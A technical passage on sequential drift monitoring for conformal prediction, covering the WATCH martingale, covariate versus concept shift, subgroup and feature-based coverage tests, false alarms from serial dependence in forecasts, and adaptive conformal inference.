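A martingale needs p-values that are independent as well as uniform. Weighted p-values computed with the right weights are not always independent, although the first four versions of the paper stated that they were. The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that once we know which past cases occurred, their order gives no more information about the next case. Prinster and colleagues found the mistake after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review their theory.

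Their counterexample has three tosses, each 0 or 1, and uses the value of the toss as the score. The first two tosses are fair and independent. The third is also fair if the first two are equal, but copies the second if they differ, so the order of the first two matters. Each weighted p-value is still uniform, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. Even with exactly correct weights, a bettor who waits for a second p-value below 0.5 and then bets 1.5 − p on the third gains 8.3% on average, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

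The correction doesn't affect the main use of WATCH, because the joint hypothesis already assumes independent cases, and these satisfy the condition. But the practical method has another gap. Once reweighting begins, it compares every new case with the same calibration set, so the p-values share that set's errors. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem directly covers only the first of these p-values. To cover the rest, they would need either a fresh calibration set for each case or the assumption that the calibration scores match their population exactly. The shared errors can cause false alarms, as with any fixed reference set, and unequal weights increase the risk by reducing the set's effective size.

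The estimated ratio is never exactly right either, so the joint hypothesis is strictly false as soon as reweighting begins. The chance of an alarm depends on how much the errors in the ratio distort the p-values.

### Experiments on adaptation

Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a dataset of 33,005 records. After 500 test cases, they made younger and better-educated patients more common. These patients were easier to predict, so the coverage of ordinary 90% prediction sets rose. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had improved. On average over 200 runs, WATCH narrowed the prediction sets and kept coverage near 90% without raising an alarm.

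Another experiment used photographs brightened to varying degrees. In the mildest test, where more than half of the images remained clean, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. WATCH also raised no alarm at medium severity, with 40% clean images, but it did at the highest severity, with 30%. Across several kinds of corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale.

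The image results are harder to interpret than the medical ones. Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted images into the clean validation data to improve the weights, which a hospital could do only if it already had examples of the coming shift. They also didn't use the prediction sets' coverage to judge harm in these tests, so the lack of an alarm at medium severity could mean either that the method adapted successfully or that it missed a harmful shift.

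### Is the speed comparison fair?

To measure detection speed, Prinster and colleagues created concept shifts by changing the outcomes of certain kinds of case, starting 100 cases after deployment. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which tracks the miss rate. The table shows average detection delays over 200 runs with weighted prediction sets. The two methods on the left have a false-alarm probability of 1%, and the two on the right have an average run length of 20,000.

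| Data | WATCH | Miss-rate test | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Miss-rate change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a limit on the false-alarm probability, WATCH detects a change three to five times as fast as the miss-rate test. Reweighting doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary martingale, which doesn't reweight, has almost the same delays as WATCH. On the medical data, the ordinary martingale takes 115 cases, and the miss-rate test with ordinary prediction sets takes 475.

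An alarm from the miss-rate test also supports a stronger conclusion than one from the martingale. The miss-rate test raises an alarm only if there is enough evidence that misses have become more common, allowing for uncertainty about the old rate, whereas the martingale can raise one even after an improvement. The miss-rate test's conclusion is stronger even though Prinster and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so that the test didn't have to wait for a large increase.

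The right half of the table suggests that most of the gap doesn't come from using scores instead of misses. The change detector also uses only misses, yet it is 9 cases slower than WATCH on the medical data, equally fast on bike rentals and 50 cases slower on superconductors. Its main disadvantage is computing time, which grows with the square of the stream's length. On the medical data it took 82 seconds, compared with 0.7 for WATCH.

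The early change also favours the martingale, which has had little time to lose wealth. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of a related test, the fixed-reference martingale of Shaer and colleagues, grows about ninefold when the shift comes after 4,000 normal cases. WATCH's delays might not grow as much, since it uses a different betting strategy, but the table can't show how WATCH would perform after a year of normal operation.

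### When both kinds of shift happen together

WATCH's diagnosis assumes that only one kind of shift has occurred. Suppose C grows to half of all patients and the standard deviation of its errors also rises from 2 to 2.5. Correct weights raise the threshold to 2.6, but marginal coverage is only 85%, because the weights can't correct for the noisier outcomes. Given enough cases, both martingales should raise an alarm, and WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift. But every new patient is of a familiar kind, and the remaining loss comes entirely from concept shift, so a hospital couldn't fix it by improving its density ratio.

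The opposite mistake is possible if the input martingale is slow or uses an unsuitable score. For example, the distance to the nearest neighbours measures how isolated a patient is, so it may hardly change when the patient mix shifts between two equally well-represented groups. If prediction errors are larger in the group that grows, the main martingale can raise an alarm when the input martingale does not, and the change in inputs would be diagnosed as concept shift.

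Oda's method measures the two kinds of shift separately. It compares a window of old cases with a window of recent ones and estimates

- how much the inputs reveal about which window a case came from;
- how much more the outcome reveals once the inputs are known.

The second quantity is zero if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, however far the inputs have moved. Both quantities were above zero for all five documented changes in the INSECTS benchmark. When both are large, the method reports a concept shift, so the user at least knows to collect outcomes and retrain.

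Oda also tested a re-implementation of WATCH on simulated streams that changed after 10,000 cases. WATCH detected an abrupt change of rule within 34 to 51 cases, while Oda's method took at least 500 to detect any change. But WATCH missed a weaker concept shift in three of five streams and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect it in the other two. In two of five streams without drift, it raised a false alarm at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. Oda attributes this to unstable density-ratio weights. These results come from the author of a competing method and cover very few streams, so they are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do.

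### When the density ratio is wrong

A poor estimate of the density ratio can trigger both martingales even if the shift is harmless. Prinster and colleagues show this with simulated inputs that no straight line can separate into old and new. With logistic regression as the classifier, the weights were wrong and WATCH raised an alarm, although coverage had gone up. With a neural network, WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. The first alarm would be diagnosed as a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting, although the classifier's error caused it.

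Estimates are also likely to be worst just after a shift, when the classifier has few new inputs to learn from. Prinster and colleagues call a shift moderate if the weights are inadequate at first and become adequate later. The main martingale may raise an alarm before that happens.

If the hospital has some outcomes from the new population, it can check the weights. Pournaderi proposes comparing the distribution of the new scores with the weighted distribution of the calibration scores. A large difference shows that the weights are wrong, that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or both. The check can't tell which explanation is right, and a small difference doesn't rule either out, since some concept shifts leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

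*A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) gives a more targeted test for a single batch of labelled data. Its score estimates how much more likely an outcome is, given the inputs, in one population than in the other. The weighted p-values average 0.5 if the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both populations, and less than 0.5 if it has changed and the estimates are good. But the test also needs an estimated density ratio for the inputs, so it has the same problem. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) adds a bias correction to this approach.

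### When new inputs are outside the old range

Reweighting can't work if the new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner whose images look like none in the calibration set. A good classifier can distinguish the new images from the old with near certainty, so each new image gets an enormous weight. Once a new image's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible diagnosis, which makes the predictor useless even though its coverage is perfect.

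An ordinary weighted p-value wouldn't reveal this, so WATCH sets ξ to 0 whenever the new case's share is α or more. This makes the p-values smaller than they should be and pushes the martingale towards an alarm. From the two alarms together, the hospital can correctly conclude that it can't rely on reweighting.

Limiting the weights can hide the problem. In the airfoil experiment, random forests sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so all such probabilities were limited to between 1% and 99%. This avoids numerical errors but gives a completely unfamiliar input the same weight as one that is merely rare.

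Even if the old and new inputs overlap, very uneven weights can make calibration unreliable. Pournaderi proves that the noise in weighted calibration shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n only if the average squared weight is finite. If a few rare inputs have become so common that this average is infinite, the noise shrinks more slowly as the calibration set grows.

The old data contain no information about how images from the new scanner relate to diagnoses, so distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift is not useful in practice for these images. In this situation, Oda's method returns a separate verdict, "incomparable", because the inputs alone almost completely separate old cases from new ones. The recommended response is to collect new data.

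A fairly small number of new outcomes may make the old model usable again. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small labelled sample from the new population to train a second model, which predicts where the old one is likely to be wrong. The rest of the sample calibrates the prediction sets. The method guarantees marginal coverage in the new population without a density ratio or a diagnosis of the shift, as long as that population doesn't change again.

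## Drift that pooled monitors cannot see

When groups B and C exchange error sizes, the miss rate in B rises from 4.6% to 31.7%, while coverage over all patients stays at 90%. A monitor that receives only the pooled scores can't detect this, even with a better betting strategy.

### Why no bet can help

1. Before the exchange, 80% of patients have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and 20% have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The same is true afterwards. If cases are independent and the scoring rule is fixed, every score, old or new, is an independent draw from one distribution.
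2. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, so the conformal p-values remain independent and uniform.
3. Every conformal test martingale is fair against such p-values, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of an alarm. With a 1% false-alarm probability, the chance of detecting the exchange is at most 1%.

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves that conformal test martingales that use the score cannot detect a drift that leaves the score distribution unchanged. If cases are independent, these are also the only drifts that no such martingale can detect. The argument extends to monitors that count misses or average the scores, because the exchange does not change the joint distribution of the stream of scores.

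The cancellation is exact only because B and C are the same size. If B made up 22% of patients and C 18%, the exchange would move a net 4% of patients from small errors to large ones. Marginal coverage would fall by about 1 point, and the best possible bet on the pooled scores would need about 5,000 cases to detect the change.

If the monitor and the prediction sets use the same score, a drift that preserves the score's distribution can't change marginal coverage, only how coverage is divided among patients. If they use different scores, marginal coverage can change without the monitor detecting it. In an image experiment, a martingale that used a digit classifier's confidence as its score didn't detect a change from handwritten digits to letters with the same distribution of confidence.

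### The visible and hidden parts of a drift

Most drifts are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the minimum number of cases a test needs, splits into two parts:

The KL divergence of new cases from old cases equals the KL divergence of new scores from old scores, plus the average, over new scores s, of the KL divergence of new cases with score s from old cases with score s.

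The split has a visible part, the divergence between the scores, and a hidden part, the average, which measures how much the cases behind a given score have changed. Hallberg Szabadváry reverses old and new. The split holds in either order, but the order used here determines the detection delay.

We can calculate both parts for the three hospital drifts. The last two columns give the average number of cases an ideal test needs to detect a drift that is present from the start, at a false-alarm probability of 1%.

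| | Total KL | Visible | Hidden | Cases, scores only | Cases, scores and groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C grows to 50% of patients | 0.223 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 120 | 20 |
| Errors shrink in A and B and grow in C | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 240 | 150 |
| B and C exchange error sizes | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | no detection | 20 |

The exchange carries slightly more information than the growth of C, but all of that information is in the relationship between group and error, which the pooled absolute error does not capture.

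Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a score loses no information only if it determines the likelihood ratio of new to old cases. After the exchange, an error of 3 is about 15 times as likely as before in group B and about one-fifteenth as likely in group C. Absolute error therefore loses information, because it gives patients with this error the same score in both groups, while the likelihood ratio puts them at opposite ends of the ranking.

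But the likelihood ratio depends on the drift, which the hospital doesn't know in advance. A score designed for the exchange between B and C equals 1 for every patient in group A, so it would miss any change in their errors. Learning which ranks to bet on, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas do, doesn't help, because uniform ranks contain no pattern to learn. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, each aimed at a different suspected drift, but has not tested this.

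### A separate monitor for each group

If the hospital records each patient's group, it can run a separate betting monitor on each group's misses. In group B, the rise in the miss rate from 4.6% to 31.7% gives a KL divergence of 0.39 per patient. The information limit, log(1/α)/KL, implies that an ideal test at the 1% level needs about 12 patients from B to detect the rise.

Running three such tests at 1% each could triple the probability of a false alarm, so the hospital divides the 1% among them (the Bonferroni correction). Each bettor must then reach a wealth of 300 instead of 100, which takes about 15 patients from B. B makes up a fifth of the caseload, so the hospital would see about 75 patients in all by then.

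| Groups monitored | Patients needed from the changed group | All patients, if it is 20% of the caseload | All patients, if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 24 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 59,049 | 40 | 200 | 4,000 |

Ten yes-or-no features define 59,049 groups if each group can require "yes", "no" or "either" for every feature. Monitoring all of them takes just over three times as many patients as monitoring one, because the required evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. A group's rarity has a much larger effect on how many patients are needed. At 20 outcomes a week, it takes about a year and a half to collect the 1,500 patients needed to detect that a rare group's miss rate has become seven times as high.

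These figures assume that the hospital knows the old miss rate in B. With 1,000 labelled test patients, it has about 200 from B. If nine of them were misses, a 97.5% upper bound on B's miss rate is 8.4%. A test against that bound needs about 26 patients from B instead of 15, or about 130 patients across all groups.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) tested many groups at once using US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in order and looked for groups that were at least twice as common among the reports as among vaccinated people. At a 10% error level, with 29 groups defined by age and sex, their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, in May. Correcting for the number of groups delayed detection only slightly. The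 replay had the benefit of hindsight, since Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for.

Monitoring of this kind is still rare in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to a fairness measure calculated by patient group, and calls this an initial probe rather than a validated clinical tool.

### Splitting the error level or averaging the evidence

The hospital can average the bettors' wealth and raise an alarm when the average reaches 100, instead of giving each group a share of the 1%. If no group has got worse, each bettor's expected wealth is at most 1, and so is the expected average, even if the bettors' results depend on one another. Averaging therefore needs no correction for multiple tests, which is why *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends it.

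Averaging never raises the alarm later than splitting. With K groups, splitting raises the alarm when the largest wealth reaches K/α. The average is at least the largest wealth divided by K, as *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) points out, so it has reached its threshold of 1/α by then. *E-values* (2019) shows that no other method is essentially better among those that treat all bettors alike and remain valid under any dependence between them.

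The gain can be tiny, though. If the bettors for A, B and C hold 1, 298 and 1 units, their average is 100, so averaging raises an alarm. Splitting would raise one only when B's bettor reached 300. The gain is larger if several groups get worse together. If all three bettors hold 100, averaging raises an alarm, but splitting would still require one of them to reach 300.

An alarm from the average doesn't always show which group has got worse. The hospital can name B at the same error level once the average reaches 100 in every set of groups that includes B: B alone, B with A, B with C, and all three. If B hasn't got worse, one of these sets consists of exactly the groups that haven't, and its average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The hospital can name B at once in both examples above. B's bettor needs 300 units only if the other two have lost everything. But if the bettors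 for A, B and C hold 1, 150 and 149 units, the overall average is 100, while A and B average 75.5 and A and C average 75. The hospital can then investigate, but it has to keep monitoring before it can name a group.

If many groups may have changed, the hospital can instead limit the expected share of groups on its list that haven't changed. One way is to name the k groups with the most wealth if each has at least K/(kα). With K = 20 groups and a limit of α = 5%, a group named alone needs 400 units, but four named together need only 100 each.

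A guarantee on the average run length is harder to combine with naming the groups that changed. Shin and colleagues note that averages of their change detectors keep the same guarantee on the time to a false alarm. But such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if nothing has changed by then, every group it names is wrong.

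One proposal is to limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For example, if a hospital expects to monitor 10,000 cases before it reports, a limit of 0.000005 per case allows an expected 5% of false names.

### Groups that nobody listed

Checking coverage by group can reveal drift only if the groups checked include the ones that change. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits prediction sets for the course of Alzheimer's disease. Marginal coverage was on target throughout, but coverage of the high-risk group was too low in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and coverage target. Coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups defined by clinical risk, while groups defined by sex, age, education or race had no average shortfall. An audit limited to demographic groups would have missed most of the shortfall.

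*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) adds noise to subgroups of different sizes and finds that common drift detectors react only when the subgroup is a large part of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) addresses this problem by automatically searching for subgroups on which the model's performance has changed.

Even a very long list of groups can't certify coverage for every x, because coverage within each group is itself an average. Suppose group B contains equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, with different error sizes. If the two error sizes swap, a monitor for B misses the change, just as the pooled monitor does. The hospital can add smoking to its list, but a similar swap can then happen within each new group.

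With continuous features, this process never ends, because random misses and misses that x determines erratically look the same in a finite sample. So if a monitor rarely raises a false alarm for a predictor with perfect conditional coverage, it must also rarely raise an alarm for one that always misses a randomly scattered 10% of patients and never misses the rest. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) uses classical testing theory to show that useful conditional guarantees are impossible.

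### What it costs to choose groups after seeing the data

A search through the record of misses for badly covered groups can find some even when coverage is exactly on target. Suppose every patient has exactly 90% coverage, and an analyst divides 1,000 patients into 50 groups of 20. The chance that at least one group has six or more misses is 43%.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem with worst-slab coverage in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. This measure is the lowest coverage found in any slice of feature space that lies between two parallel planes and meets a minimum size. In a simulation with eight features and 1,500 test cases, worst-slab coverage was 79% even though the true coverage was 90% for every x. It was 74% for prediction sets with very uneven coverage, so the measure barely distinguished them from sets with uniform coverage.

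One way to avoid this is to search for groups in one half of the data and test them in the other, which halves the number of cases available for each task. Another is to set a significance level in advance that allows for every group the search could find, as in the table with 59,049 groups.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a betting test that lets an auditor change groups along the way. The hypothesis is that every group above a chosen minimum size meets a performance standard. The auditor repeats three steps:

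1. Use the results so far to choose a group that might fall short.
2. Draw a new case from that group and bet that the system will fail on it.
3. Add the result to the record, update the wealth, and stop if the wealth has reached 1/α.

If the standard allows at most 10% failures and the auditor suspects a rate of 30%, each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 3 and each success multiplies it by 0.78. If every large enough group meets the standard, the auditor can't expect to profit however they choose groups, because they choose before learning the outcome. The auditor therefore needs no correction for the number of groups considered, but loses money on each wrong guess. If the auditor picks the right group from the start and its failure rate is 30%, an ideal test at the 5% level needs about 20 cases. In some experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 20 cases were also enough.

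An auditor testing a language model can request cases from any group. A hospital can't choose who arrives next, but in a betting test it can place no bets on patients outside the suspected group. It then has to wait for patients from that group, so the main drawback is still the long wait when the group is rare.

Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues pass a system by rejecting a different hypothesis, which is that after some point within a fixed budget of cases, every group the auditor chooses is failing. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the auditor's search didn't work. It certifies the system only if the search is guaranteed to find a failing group whenever one exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

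### Measuring conditional coverage with a classifier

To find badly covered patients, Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from a patient's features whether the prediction set contains the truth. If conditional coverage is exactly 90%, no classifier can do better than predicting a 90% chance of coverage for everyone. Any real improvement on that constant shows that coverage is uneven.

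Their recommended measure asks only whether the classifier puts a patient's coverage above or below 90%:

- If it predicts above, the classifier earns 0.1 for a covered patient and loses 0.9 for a miss.
- If it predicts below, it earns 0.9 for a miss and loses 0.1 for a covered patient.

The average result equals the average distance between conditional coverage and 90% if the classifier is perfect. An imperfect classifier gives a lower result on average, so only sampling noise can make the measure exaggerate the problem. Each case must be scored by a classifier trained on other cases.

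In the simulation with uneven coverage, the average distance was 9.8 percentage points, and the method estimated 9.1 from 1,500 cases. When coverage was 90% everywhere, it estimated −0.5 points. A common alternative, which clusters cases by their features and averages the coverage gaps, gave 1.6 points when coverage was uneven and 1.4 when it was even. Only one of the eight features affected coverage, so the clusters mixed well-covered and badly covered cases.

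The result depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, clustering recovered 34% of the largest unevenness that any method found, while LightGBM, a fast decision-tree method, recovered 69%. A value near zero could therefore mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier missed the pattern.

After deployment, the hospital could repeat the measurement on recent patients, but comparing the totals wouldn't reveal the exchange between B and C. With a perfect classifier, the measure is 8.7 points both before and after the exchange, because the badly covered group is the same size. Applying the old classifier to new patients works better, because it still predicts high coverage in B and low coverage in C, and its average result therefore falls from 8.7 points to −2.2.

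### Betting on features

A classifier of this kind can also set the stakes in a sequential test. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of a chosen quantile, the value that an outcome should stay below with a given probability. Before each outcome, a bettor uses the available features to bet either that the outcome is more likely to fall below the forecast than it should be, or that it is less likely. An algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature as results arrive, and the weights show which features expose the errors. If the errors persist and depend on these features in a suitable way, the expected detection time is finite, even if outcomes depend on one another.

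Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model, was tested on sales data from Rossmann drugstores. For quantiles near the middle of the distribution, tests that used only the record of past hits and misses rarely found a problem, but tests that also considered whether there was a promotion or whether the day was a Saturday did find one.

The method tests whether coverage is right for every combination of the features, not whether it has changed. In the three-group example, coverage is wrong even before any drift, because the miss rate in C is 31.7% instead of 10%. A bettor who knew this would raise an alarm after about 130 patients even without drift. To use the method as a drift monitor, the hospital would have to either calibrate each group separately first or bet against each group's old miss rate.

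Also, the bettor can use only the features that the hospital records. Antonov and colleagues prove that a test with less information keeps its limit on false alarms but may have no power. If no recorded feature helps distinguish patients in B from those in C, this test cannot detect the exchange any better than a pooled monitor can.

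## Dependence and adaptation

If the cases were never exchangeable, a monitor can raise an alarm even when nothing has changed. A common reason is serial dependence, where each case resembles the ones just before it. When a model keeps learning after deployment, its learning can also trigger a false alarm or hide a real change.

### False alarms in a stable series

Suppose a hospital forecasts its number of emergency patients each day. Each day's forecast error is 0.9 times the previous day's error plus fresh random noise, perhaps because flu outbreaks last for weeks. The errors follow the same normal distribution every day, so there is no drift, and a range of ±1.645 standard deviations covers 90% of days in the long run.

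The errors still aren't exchangeable. Exchangeability requires every pair of errors to have the same correlation, as any two draws from Pólya's urn do. Here the correlation is 0.9 for consecutive days, 0.35 for days ten apart and almost zero for days a hundred apart.

Misses therefore cluster, with a 64% chance of a miss on the day after a miss and a 4% chance on the day after a covered outcome. The betting monitor described earlier multiplies its wealth by 1.81 after each miss, so eight misses in a row turn 1 unit into 115, enough for an alarm at the 1% level. The probability that any given eight consecutive days are all misses is at least 0.4% in this series, compared with 1 in 100 million if days were independent.

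The alarm correctly rejects the hypothesis that no day has more than a 10% chance of being a miss, given what happened before. But this doesn't mean that the forecasts have got worse. If the hospital knew the factor of 0.9, it could subtract the predictable part of each error and monitor only the remaining noise, which is exchangeable.

### Forecasts with overlapping outcomes

Forecasting several steps at once creates dependence because consecutive forecasts cover some of the same outcomes. Han and colleagues studied three forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public data streams: two of transformer oil temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The models' parameters were frozen. At every step, the models forecast the next 96 values, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes.

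A small additional model, the adapter, learned from past outcomes to correct the forecasts. The score was the sum of the adapter's 96 squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. A conformal test martingale monitored these scores with α = 5%, and an alarm changed how quickly the adapter learned.

To isolate the effect of overlap, Han and colleagues simulated outcomes by adding normal noise of constant size to known forecasts. In one version, every forecast had 96 fresh noise values. In the other, all forecasts drew on a single noise series, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. Nothing drifted in either version. The table shows how many of 60 runs, each 20,000 steps long, raised an alarm. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random numbers for breaking ties.

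| How the scores were computed | Fresh outcomes | Reused outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| With the true forecast and noise level | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
| With an adapter that was still learning | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

If the scores were exchangeable, at most 3 of 60 runs would raise an alarm on average. The reused outcomes break this limit because one unusually large error raises 96 consecutive scores. This produces a long run of small p-values, and the bettor wins on each one. When the noise is independent, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and zero from 96 steps onwards.

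With scores based on the true forecast, the result was nearly the same for heavy-tailed noise, autocorrelated noise and forecasts of 24 or 192 steps. When the adapter was learning, heavy-tailed noise was also a problem without overlap, and 11 of 60 runs with fresh outcomes raised an alarm.

On the real streams, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs, although exchangeable scores would produce at most 9 alarms on average. A stricter threshold hardly helped. Even at α = 0.0001%, the martingale raised an alarm in all 90 runs where the adapter learned the noise level.

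The 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent streams would, because they repeat the same five streams with three models, three random seeds, two feedback timings and two versions of the adapter. Some of the martingale's alarms may also reflect real drift, or slow patterns such as seasons. When Han and colleagues used a CUSUM detector calibrated to allow for dependence, it still raised an alarm in 144 of the 180 runs, including every run on four of the five streams. The simulation is therefore cleaner evidence that overlap alone is enough to trigger the martingale's alarms.

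The alarms also occur without adaptation. When Han and colleagues scored the frozen models' own errors, scaled by each model's error size in the training data, all 45 runs raised an alarm.

### Keeping only every 96th score

Forecasts made 96 steps apart share no outcomes, so an obvious remedy is to run the martingale on only every 96th score. Having far fewer scores by itself makes an alarm less likely, so Han and colleagues compared each thinned sequence with an equally long block of consecutive scores from the same run.

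When the adapter learned the noise level and received outcomes immediately, 63% of the consecutive blocks triggered an alarm, but only 3.2% of the thinned sequences did. With a realistic delay of 96 steps, the figures were 67% and 4.4%. With a fixed noise level, 8.7% and 10.6% of the thinned sequences triggered an alarm, above the nominal 5%.

In the simulation with known forecasts and independent noise, thinning provably restores the false-alarm guarantee, because every remaining score depends on a separate block of noise. The proof doesn't extend to the real streams, for two reasons:

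- Forecast errors can be dependent even without shared outcomes. Errors in one-step-ahead forecasts never overlap, yet those of the frozen models raised an alarm in all 45 runs with the training-data scale, and in 12 of 45 when recent errors set the scale.
- An adapter that is still learning carries information from old outcomes into its later forecasts, so its scores remain linked however far apart they are.

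A low alarm rate on a few hundred scores could also mean the test has become too weak to detect anything. None of 45 thinned martingales on the adapter's scores raised a new alarm within 960 steps after an artificial lasting change.

An adapter can also cause alarms while its estimates settle. Han and colleagues simulated a stable process in which the adapter began with a poor estimate of the noise. As the estimate improved, the scores rose, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. When they held the noise estimate fixed, between 1 and 3 runs did. Extending the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps eliminated the alarms. On the real streams, all 45 runs still raised an alarm with the estimate fixed, so settling estimates can't explain those alarms.

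False alarms do harm if the system acts on them automatically. With immediate feedback, the adapter's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, most of which included deliberately corrupted outcomes. Part of the alarm response was to give new outcomes more weight, and removing that part reduced the number to 1. Immediate feedback is impossible in real use because the last of the 96 outcomes is still in the future. With delayed feedback and the full alarm response, errors grew out of control in only 2 of 450 runs.

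### Adjusting the sets after every outcome

When exchangeability is implausible, a hospital can instead use a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose replacing the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The threshold for case t is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower αₜ gives a larger set. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. With a 90% target, a miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a covered case raises it by 0.0005, so nine covered cases offset one miss.

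After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof has three steps.

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome. The next case can't be a miss, so αₜ goes up. If αₜ rises above 1, the set is empty, the next case must be a miss, and αₜ goes down. Since each step is smaller than γ, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up all the updates gives αₜ after T cases as α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses).
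3. The left side of this equation is bounded, so the number of misses can't differ from αT by more than a fixed amount. Dividing by T gives the bound.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the data are generated, so they can drift, depend on one another or come from an adversary trying to make the method fail. The method does require the outcome of each prediction, because the update uses errₜ.

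With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore informative only over long periods.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. They plotted coverage over windows of 500 trading days for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed α failed visibly on them. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed α, coverage moved far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

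### Correct coverage over time can be useless

A rule can output every possible outcome for nine cases, output the empty set for the tenth, and repeat. Its coverage over time is exactly 90% for any data, but every prediction set is useless. If one clinic's patients are always the tenth cases, coverage for its patients is zero.

Choosing the 10% at random gives the procedure mentioned earlier, which meets the definition of conditional coverage without using the data. It is just as useless, because coverage is either 100% or 0% once the draw is known.

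Adaptive conformal inference behaves much like this rule if γ is very large. With γ = 10, the long-run bound shrinks to about 1/T, but a miss at αₜ = 0.1 lowers αₜ to −8.9, and the next nine sets contain every possible value. Even at γ = 0.05, three misses in a row starting from αₜ = 0.1 make the next set infinite, compared with 23 at γ = 0.005.

Even with a sensible step size, the method doesn't provide conditional coverage. In the three-group example, the average miss rate is 10% both before the drift and after groups B and C swap error sizes, so the method keeps the threshold near 2.0 and coverage stays uneven across the groups.

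Later work, including *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, measures performance by regret, a running total of how far a method falls short of a chosen standard. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, object that the usual versions of regret don't correspond to standard kinds of coverage. They propose

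regret = sum over t of E|P(case t is covered, given past data and any random draws) − (1 − α)|.

This measure adds up the size of the coverage error at every step, so an error in one direction can't cancel an error in the other. The everything-or-nothing rule has an error of 10 points nine times out of ten and 90 points the rest of the time. Its average error is 18 points per case, and more data never reduces it.

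Liang and colleagues also propose DriftOCP, a method that works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on cases. Each round takes its threshold from the scores in the previous round. After every case, the method checks all recent stretches of the current round for too many or too few misses. If any stretch has either, the method starts again with short rounds, so that old data soon stop affecting the threshold.

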